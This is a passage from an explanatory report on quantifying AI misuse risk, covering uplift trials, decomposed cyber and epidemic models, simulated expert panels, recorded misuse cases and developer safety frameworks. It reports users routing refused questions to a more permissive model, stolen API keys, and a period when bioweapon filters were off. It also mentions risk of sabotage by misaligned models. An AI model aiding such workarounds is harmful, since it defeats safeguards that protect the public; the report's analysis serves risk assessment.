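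The trial's result applies to models from mid-2025, which more capable ones have since replaced. Scale Labs reports a later study in which novices with AI did better than trained experts on several biology benchmarks, but these were computer-based tasks. The forecasters expected little change in the laboratory. Their median forecast was a success rate of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Earlier panels badly underestimated AI on written tests, so a developer shouldn't rely on these forecasts without a new trial.

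### From a test result to a risk

The panels above estimated the probability of an epidemic directly from a test result. Righetti breaks that estimate into six factors for one class of scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group causes an epidemic. The model starts with the number of people with a given level of training. It multiplies this by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Leaving out the number of deaths gives the probability of an epidemic.

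Righetti then asks what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped plan attacks. The number of people capable of an attack would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained specialists. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model put in their own numbers and got a yearly probability of 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it.

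An uplift trial can improve the estimate of who could make a virus, but no capability test can measure how many people would try. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million laboratory biologists with doctorates would try each year, and that AI would double the much lower rates for everyone else. Without that doubling, the final probability would be 40% to 50% lower, according to a rough calculation from the model's central values. The 90% range for the final probability is 0.15% to 13%.

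These results are close to those of Williams and colleagues but only weakly confirm them. Righetti is an author of both studies, and used data from a forecasting survey to set some of the model's values. The studies also cover different events, since a lone attacker is only one way people could cause an epidemic.

### Decomposing cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI developed a more detailed method. Murray and colleagues choose a set of scenarios, break each into factors and steps, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick measurable indicators of AI capability, ask experts how each factor would change as the indicators rise, and use simulation to combine the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and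 large companies, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states.

The selection began with lists of actors, targets and types of attack, which can be combined in about 560 ways. The researchers kept combinations that were common in the past, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. They admit that this favours familiar scenarios and could exclude, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars. They think the bias may be acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months. A developer looking for novel misuse could ask experts to review the combinations that were dropped only because nobody had seen them yet.

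For each scenario, the expected yearly harm is

H = A × F × P × D

where A is the number of attackers, F the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and D the damage from a success. P is the product of the probabilities of the steps s₁ to sₙ, which here also depend on B, the benchmark performance of the attacker's AI system:

P = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

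In an example with made-up numbers, an attack on small hospitals requires getting into the network, spreading through it and disrupting care. Without AI, these steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so P, their product, is 0.10. With AI, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, so P is 0.18.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
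| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Probability of success | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $52 million | 5.2 |

Expected harm increases fivefold, although no single factor doubles. A developer that tested only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would find a 1.8-fold uplift and miss most of the increase.

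Small errors in the factors multiply in the same way. For example, each of the four values without AI might have a 90% range from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined range is a factor of 3^√4 = 9 in each direction, or $1.1 million to $90 million. If they share a cause, such as a general underestimate of how organised the attackers are, the factor is 3⁴ = 81, and the range is about $120,000 to $810 million. The average also rises above the central estimate of $10 million, to about 2.4 times that figure with independent errors and more than 30 times with fully shared errors. Whether the experts' errors have a common source can therefore matter more than the size of any one error.

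The SaferAI method partly accounts for this. Its simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very bad outcomes. If it drew each factor from a different expert, most of those outcomes would disappear. But the method doesn't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. It also represents uncertainty about the average attack, not the variation between attacks. Murray and colleagues say this probably underestimates the total risk where a few events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

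### Nine experts and fifty estimates

Filling in such a model takes a lot of work. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round study that followed the IDEA protocol. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Its indicators were two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each of ten factors, the experts considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They answered questions such as how likely an attacker is to complete a step using an AI system that can solve a given task but none harder. Each expert made 50 estimates and gave a range and reasons for each.

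The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far apart two estimates can be. Disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some answers also appeared to be mistakes. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of their figure for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same answer for all five tasks.

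It is also unclear how a benchmark score relates to the factors. The researchers had to use both benchmarks for phishing too, although neither tests the ability to deceive people. An expert who knows that a model can solve a hard puzzle must still guess what else it can do and how criminals would use it. This guess is just as hard with the decomposition, though the decomposition makes it explicit.

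The method does make errors easier to find. Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers would notice bad figures by altering three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, as well as the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one expert, but nobody could run a similar check on a single overall estimate such as "21% by 2030".

### Language models as panellists

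Nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. They described five imaginary experts with different backgrounds and asked the model to answer as each one. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as high. Two quantities that are each 70% lower are enough to produce such a gap, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

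In the models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues think part of the reduction came from ranges that were too narrow. For example, the best guess for the damage without AI might be $1 million, with a small chance of enormous losses raising the average to $3 million. A simulated expert who raises the best guess to $1.2 million but gives a narrow, symmetrical range reduces the average by 60% while intending to increase it. The researchers advise against using any of their exact numbers for decisions yet.

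Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. Their main test used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results, Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. With the best closed models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other systems.

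Some of this accuracy came from easy distinctions. BountyBench's three types of task have very different success rates, and the average for each type alone has a correlation of 0.79 with the results. Within a type, the simulated panels' correlation was 0.71. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. The panels therefore relied mostly on knowledge of how capable each named system is, which is useful for predicting benchmark scores but is not knowledge about criminals.

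The simulated experts were also overconfident. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. Estimating the effect of a new frontier model requires this kind of extrapolation.

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies originally done with human experts, including SaferAI's ransomware study and one on rising sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities, and disagreed most about distant dates and open-ended counts. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz read the written reasons and found that one question was ambiguous. After they clarified it, the simulated estimates became consistent. Testing questionnaires may be the best current use of simulated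 panels, because an organiser can try one out in an afternoon and fix unclear questions before taking up human experts' time.

### Agreement with experts and accuracy on tail events

Panels simulated by language models could agree with human experts and still be wrong about catastrophes, because nobody has checked the human estimates either. The models learn from the same reports and articles that experts read, so both may share a mistake. Agreement also depends on which experts are asked, since the simulated estimates in an earlier SaferAI test closely matched only one of two expert groups.

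The benchmark tests don't fill this gap, because their success rates are mostly far from zero. An average error of five percentage points is small for a success rate of 40%, but too large to distinguish a tail scenario with a probability of 0.1% from one with a probability of 3%. A high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, since estimates that were all ten times too high would still correlate perfectly with the truth. In the ransomware study, the human experts' ranges developed longer upper tails as AI capability increased, while the simulated experts' ranges showed no such pattern. The two panels therefore differed most in the upper tail, which is the part of the distribution that matters for catastrophes.

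One advantage of simulated panels is that they can answer the thousands of questions needed to test small probabilities under the rule of three. No human panel would estimate the chance of a serious attack next year for each of 3,000 hospitals, but a language model could, and a developer could compare its answers with the incidents that followed. Because one piece of malware can hit many hospitals at once, the cases would not be fully independent, and the test would need to cover several years or several kinds of target.

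## Did earlier predictions of AI misuse match what was recorded?

Nobody can yet check the panels' estimates of catastrophic misuse, but older predictions about more ordinary misuse have had several years to come true. Two groups of experts listed likely types of AI misuse before chatbots became popular. Most of the types that AI developers have since reported were on at least one of the lists. This is only limited evidence that the experts predicted well, because the types were broad and developers see only part of the misuse that occurs.

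### Two lists from before ChatGPT

The first list came out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford of experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described 19 types of misuse that seemed plausible within five years. Eight concerned digital security, five physical attacks and six politics. They presented these as illustrations, "not intended to be definitive forecasts", and noted that some were already happening on a small scale. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. They also predicted more generally that AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets.

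The second list was a ranking. In February 2019, 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government met for two days at a workshop run by University College London (UCL). They considered crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years, including examples that the organisers had found in research, news and fiction. Small groups compared the crimes on four scales: harm, profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers averaged and standardised the ratings, and gave each crime the score

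score = min(achievability + difficulty of stopping it, harm + profit)

The six crimes with the highest scores were audio and video impersonation, driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

Taking the lower of the two sums works against tail scenarios. Suppose a crime gets 0.5 for the first sum and 1 for the second. Its score would be 0.5 even if the crime were a hundred times more harmful than the participants thought. The participants rated an attempt to crash financial markets as very harmful but hard to achieve, and it ended up in the middle of the ranking.

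### What developers have found

The largest set of recorded cases concerns hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein classified each user's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Most users wanted help preparing for attacks, and 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop tools for them. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already broken into.

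Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more serious cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking operations, AI carried out or coordinated part of the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. One French-speaking activist tracked 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers, and got into at least 14. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they show what some attackers can do but aren't evidence of typical misuse.

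These cases fit the general prediction from 2018. Brundage and colleagues also suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their targets' language. In one of Anthropic's cases, a China-based operator who didn't speak Arabic used Claude to run a covert recruitment effort in the Syrian dialect.

Predictions about propaganda correctly described what people would produce, but it is less clear that AI has made propaganda more effective. Anthropic found a French advertising company running about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little attention. Across Anthropic's nine influence cases, the largest real audiences belonged to state media that already had listeners and viewers.

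OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that reached further than most. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the published material was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that used AI to promote a fake Israeli think tank and seems to have reached few people.

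Fraud is the type of misuse with the most evidence from outside the AI companies. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. An investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme Frontline, presented in ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), found that American technology plays a key role in the growth of industrial-scale scams. In 2024, Hong Kong police said an employee of a multinational company had been tricked into paying out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of colleagues.

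### Comparing the predictions with the record

| Predicted type | List (UCL rating) | Recorded by late 2026? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing and scams | Both (high) | Yes | Strong: two developers and a press investigation |
| Faked audio and video | Both (high) | Yes | Strong for fraud, though mainly from police |
| Fake news and influence campaigns | Both (high) | Yes | Strong that they exist, weak that AI widened their reach |
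| Automated hacking | Both (medium) | Yes | Strong: hundreds of accounts |
| Automated search for software flaws | 2018 report | Yes | Moderate: one developer |
| State surveillance of critics | 2018 report | Yes | Moderate: many detailed cases, but one developer |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 2018 report | Yes | Moderate: the accuser competes with the accused |
| Large-scale blackmail | UCL (high) | Partly | Moderate: extortion of companies, not of many individuals |
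| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Both (high) | Not in developers' reports | Weak: chatbot developers would rarely see it |
| Terrorist drone swarms | Both (medium) | Not in developers' reports | Weak, for the same reason |
| Poisoned training data | Both (medium) | Not in developers' reports | Weak: victims may not notice |

The predictions matched what was recorded partly because the types of misuse they named were so broad. "Automated hacking" covers so much that it would have been surprising if nobody had recorded a case, and phishing was already common in 2018. Winning entries about ransomware and scams in OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge would match recorded cases just as easily. A stricter test would need predictions of how many cases would occur and by when.

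It is also unclear whether the predictions came true on time. The five years that Brundage and colleagues considered ended in early 2023, but OpenAI began publishing its misuse reports about a year later, and most of the cases in the table date from 2025 and 2026. Either the misuse came a few years later than predicted, or it happened on time and nobody was collecting the evidence.

The UCL ranking is also hard to score, because it combined how likely a crime was with how bad it would be, while the record mostly shows whether the crime happened. So a crime it rated low could become common without proving the ranking wrong.

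One rating, for AI-assisted stalking, does look like a mistake. The participants rated it low because they thought it had "no meaningful scope for operating at scale", though they included some monitoring by repressive societies in this category. By 2026, an Iranian security organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year and was using Claude for some of its work. A lone consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards.

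The participants seem to have assumed that watching one person would always take a lot of another person's time. An organiser looking for novel misuse could ask experts which crimes are rare today only because they take so much work.

### Misuse that neither list contained

Neither list included stealing access to AI models to commit other crimes. Both covered attacks on AI systems, but those attacks aimed to disrupt, deceive or copy the system. In Anthropic's cases, criminals stole customers' access keys to resell them or to run their own attacks at the victim's expense. The activity then appeared to come from the victim. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed to get access to it.

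The lists also missed the use of AI to engineer conventional weapons. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to misuse drones and other robots they could buy. But Anthropic found a group in Yemen using several copies of Claude to develop software for guided rockets, with one writing code and another reviewing it. The group's field test appears to have failed. A Russia-based group used Claude to write software for an autonomous drone swarm and tested some of it on real hardware.

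Biological misuse was missing too, although it is now one of the threats that worry developers most. Anthropic describes five cases of scientists who got around its regional restrictions to do research that could help either medicine or weapons. One asked for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, so these cases are much weaker evidence of misuse than a theft or a fraud.

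Much of the other novelty came from combining familiar methods. Anthropic says that none of the hacking cases it reported depended on an entirely new technique. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. The 2026 report of the same title says that they typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different tasks.

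A China-based company filled a network of more than 20 dating apps with AI personas but advertised the apps as fully human. It also paid real people, about one for every three personas, to make the video calls that the personas couldn't. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Brundage and colleagues had predicted that chatbots would win people's trust through long conversations, but not that operators would hire humans to make the chatbots believable.

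Reviewers who check each part of a scenario against a list could easily overlook a new combination. Guru and colleagues gave the maximum risk score of 100 to a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The campaign used 30 techniques from the standard catalogue, fewer than several low-risk users did. It stood out because an AI agent linked the techniques and decided what to do next, and the catalogue has no category for that. A developer should therefore treat a combination as a separate scenario class if it greatly changes the probability of success or the harm.

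### What developers can't see

A developer sees only the misuse that it detects on its own models. The 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic banned for hacking, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic also cannot follow influence operations once they go live, so it has to rely on outside researchers and other companies to learn what happened next.

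Differences in detection rates can make the less common of two threats look more common. Suppose a developer finds 100 cases of fraud and 10 of covert surveillance. If it detects half of all fraud but only 2% of surveillance, there were actually 200 cases of fraud and 500 of surveillance.

Better detection can also make a threat appear to grow. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection alone would explain the whole increase only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at finding the riskier accounts relative to the others. That is a large improvement for one year, but not impossible for a company that was rebuilding its detection systems.

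Developers may have no record of the most careful users. The surveillance platform in Mali runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it. The operators of one service for biologists automatically sent a more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse.

Prevention also lowers the number of recorded cases. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models, because safeguards blocked the work on stronger ones. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic's report includes no misuse of its most capable models. This may mean that the safeguards work, that people misused those models undetected, or both. A developer that removed a safeguard because it had seen few cases could allow the misuse that the safeguard was preventing.

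The absence of a catastrophe says even less, because the rule of three requires far more non-events than a few years can provide.

Developers could estimate how much they miss by comparing their records. Suppose two developers look for groups that use both of their models. The first finds 60, the second finds 40, and 12 groups are on both lists. The second developer has found 20% of the first developer's groups (12 of 60). If it finds the same share of all such groups, there are 40 / 0.2 = 200 of them, and the two developers together have missed 112. The method assumes that the developers detect groups independently. In practice they share tips, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. Groups that are hard for both developers to find also make the estimate too low.

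### Using base rates for the first steps

Despite these gaps, recorded cases can help estimate the early steps of a scenario, such as how many people attempt misuse and what help they ask for, because these steps happen often enough to count. There are few or no recorded cases of the later steps, such as an attack growing into a disaster.

Suppose that a developer finds 40 accounts a year whose users want help attacking hospitals, and believes that it detects between 20% and 80% of them. The true number is then between 50 and 200. Experts estimate that one attempt in ten succeeds and that one success in 1,000 causes a major disaster. The expected number of disasters a year is

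50 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.005 to 200 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.02

Uncertainty about detection changes the result by a factor of four. If the experts' estimates for the last step ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, that range combined with the uncertainty about detection would put the result between 0.0005 and 0.2, a factor of 400. The count of attempts is a firm starting point, but most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the last step, which the record doesn't cover.

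The developer also has to count the right event. Claude helped 6.5% of banned users move through a network, but that figure is not a success rate, because others may have done so without Claude. Similarly, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That number measures how often such researchers get around the company's restrictions. It can't replace Righetti's assumption about how many trained biologists would attempt an attack, which remains a matter of judgment.

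## How do AI developers choose and weight threat scenarios?

Developers can start by counting attempts at misuse, but they still have to decide which scenarios deserve effort. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for that decision, and all three focus on a few severe threats. They explain fairly clearly why they include each threat, but publish much less about how likely they think it is.

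### OpenAI's five criteria

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed itself to a continual search for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had identified yet. Its Preparedness Challenge, which was still open at the time, had a similar aim. In version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company describes a "holistic risk assessment" instead. This draws on OpenAI's own research and, "where appropriate", on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. A capability becomes a "tracked category", which OpenAI measures before each major release, only if the risk meets five criteria:

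| Criterion | Requirement | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Threats whose mechanism nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | Tests of the model can closely track the potential for harm | Harm that depends mainly on how people behave |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Smaller attacks, however frequent |
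| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale, at that cost or for that actor | Crimes that AI makes only slightly easier |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it | Slow harm that society can still correct |

None of the criteria concerns probability. A threat can be novel without being "net new". For example, a type of fraud that OpenAI had never listed would be novel to the company, but it wouldn't be net new if criminals could have committed it as cheaply and on as large a scale in 2021.

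The requirement that a threat be measurable can exclude a more likely scenario and keep a less likely one. Suppose one type of misuse has a 2% yearly chance of causing severe harm, but the harm depends on how thousands of victims react, which no test of the model can measure. Another type has a 0.1% yearly chance and a good laboratory benchmark. Only the second can become a tracked category, although the first is 20 times as likely to cause severe harm.

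OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked categories to its "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It still works on threat models and tests for research categories, and it still builds safeguards against requests for help with nuclear weapons. But it has set no nuclear capability threshold that would require stronger safeguards before a release.

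OpenAI has a good reason to want measurements, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But for a threat that no benchmark covers, a developer could use counts of detected misuse or a panel's estimates as the trigger.

### Two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI now uses two definitions of severe harm, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

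An AI-assisted attack on a hospital network that killed 200 people would therefore count as severe under the governance framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework's financial threshold is also more than a hundred times lower. These lower thresholds cover many more scenarios, but the words "single incident" may still exclude some large harms. If criminals used AI to steal $5 billion in a year from a million people, each theft might count as a separate incident.

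The change of definition also affected persuasion, which was a tracked category in 2023. The highest threshold in that version, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It would instead rely on its usage rules and on investigations of influence operations. Mowshowitz replied that the developer is still responsible even if society also needs to act.

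The record of misuse gives some support to OpenAI's decision to drop the persuasion category, because there is little evidence that AI has made propaganda reach more people. But that record covers past models, and the decision removed the commitment to test for persuasion before each release, when a developer would want to notice a change. It also conflicted with the results of OpenAI's own contest, in which most entrants had stressed persuasion.

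OpenAI partly restored persuasion in the governance framework, as "harmful manipulation". It estimates the severity and probability of harm for three other categories: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It doesn't yet do so for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The framework sets three capability tiers for each of the other categories but none for manipulation.

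### Anthropic's short list

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four threats. Two are clearly about misuse: people with limited resources making known chemical or biological weapons, and better-resourced teams making new ones. The other two are sabotage by AI models and the automation of research, which could upset the balance of power between countries.

In choosing these threats, Anthropic looked for high potential damage combined with high likelihood, and for a clear contribution from AI beyond what other technologies add. It also considered whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would give early warning. If a threat gives little warning, a developer has more reason to prevent it than to wait and respond.

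Anthropic also checks scenarios against history. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or caused little damage, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. This is a sensible defence against vivid stories, which people tend to judge to be more likely than they are. But it could also exclude crimes that were rare only because they took so much work, such as the stalking that the London workshop rated low, unless somebody thinks of the reason why AI would make them common.

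Anthropic's priorities depend on the exception. Biological attacks by individuals and small groups have been rare and have killed few people. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, for example, killed five. The case for prioritizing biological weapons therefore rests on predictions about what AI will change, such as Righetti's estimate of how many more people could make a virus.

In a footnote, Anthropic says it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages and sometimes reasons "informally" about which threats would score highest. One of the few calculations it gives concerns sabotage. If AI models made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't say there how likely the catastrophe is.

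Defining the threat more precisely can also narrow the search. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. There may be only hundreds of these experts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. An AI system that helped a team find a method requiring no such expert might cause the same harm without clearly crossing the threshold.

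### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which act on goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also became less sure of its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements in the models.

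A failure of safeguards matters more for misuse. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this filtering from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic then retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

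A small gap can have a large effect on an estimate that assumes the safeguards are working. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, so that 5% get through. If a tenth of all dangerous requests bypass the filter completely, the share that gets through is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

or nearly three times as high. Contractors are probably less dangerous than unknown users, so the real effect may have been much smaller. But a risk estimate should include some probability that a safeguard isn't running at all.

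### Why Anthropic has no cyber chapter

Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for hacking, yet neither risk report has a separate chapter on cyberattacks. The main reason seems to be that Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophe" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Mowshowitz understands Anthropic's argument to be that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but finds the exclusion odd. The check against history supports this argument, since cyberattacks are very common but have rarely killed people.

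Anthropic's emphasis on expected damages could favour including threats too small to count as catastrophes. To take made-up numbers, a 20% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500 people gives 100 expected deaths a year, and so does a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000. A developer that considers only catastrophes would include the epidemic and exclude the attack without comparing them. There are reasons to give the larger event more weight, because society may find it much harder to recover from, but a developer that does this is no longer choosing by expected damages alone.

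Cyberattacks can also make other threats worse, a factor Anthropic considers. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the developer's filters. Anthropic counts protection against such theft among its safeguards, so the risk report covers part of the problem under other headings.

Despite the missing chapter, Anthropic does monitor misuse and publish cyber test results for new models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the two models have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it has released. It also has a separate framework for complying with laws. But its risk reports don't give an overall rating for cyber misuse that readers could compare with the rating for biological weapons.

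OpenAI, by contrast, includes cybersecurity among its three tracked categories, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), the company announced that tests and expert assessments of its coming model Astra did not let it "rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release. This approach does not require a precise probability, because uncertainty alone is enough to trigger caution, but it works only for threats that OpenAI already tracks.

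### Google DeepMind's paths to harm

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so, which it calls "critical capability levels". The framework's third version, from September 2025, covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also covers automated AI research and models that might resist human control.

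Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The two companies had access to much the same public research, so the difference probably reflects how they define severe harm and what they think a test can measure. Starting from paths to harm encourages staff to ask what else could lead to the same result, but they can list only the paths they foresee.

### What the law requires

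The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about scenarios than the other legal texts. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. This comes closer to requiring a search for novel threats than the companies' own criteria do.

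For each risk they identify, signatories to the Code must develop scenarios, build a risk model from them and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They can draw on incident data, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with members of the public. Their methods should be at least "state of the art", but estimates can be given in words or numbers. A developer can therefore meet the format requirement by rating a risk "moderate", without saying whether that means 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The Code also doesn't require anyone to score earlier estimates against later events.

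California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but not to write scenarios or estimate probabilities. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. People directed most of the hacking operations that Anthropic has described, so similar ones might fall outside the definition even if they caused enough damage to meet its threshold.

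New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish their frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These reports could eventually provide base rates from outside the companies' own investigations, though only for detected incidents.

The laws resemble the companies' documents because each has influenced the other. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in all three places. OpenAI's governance framework, in turn, now uses the EU's four risk categories and damage thresholds like California's.

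### The case for a few threats

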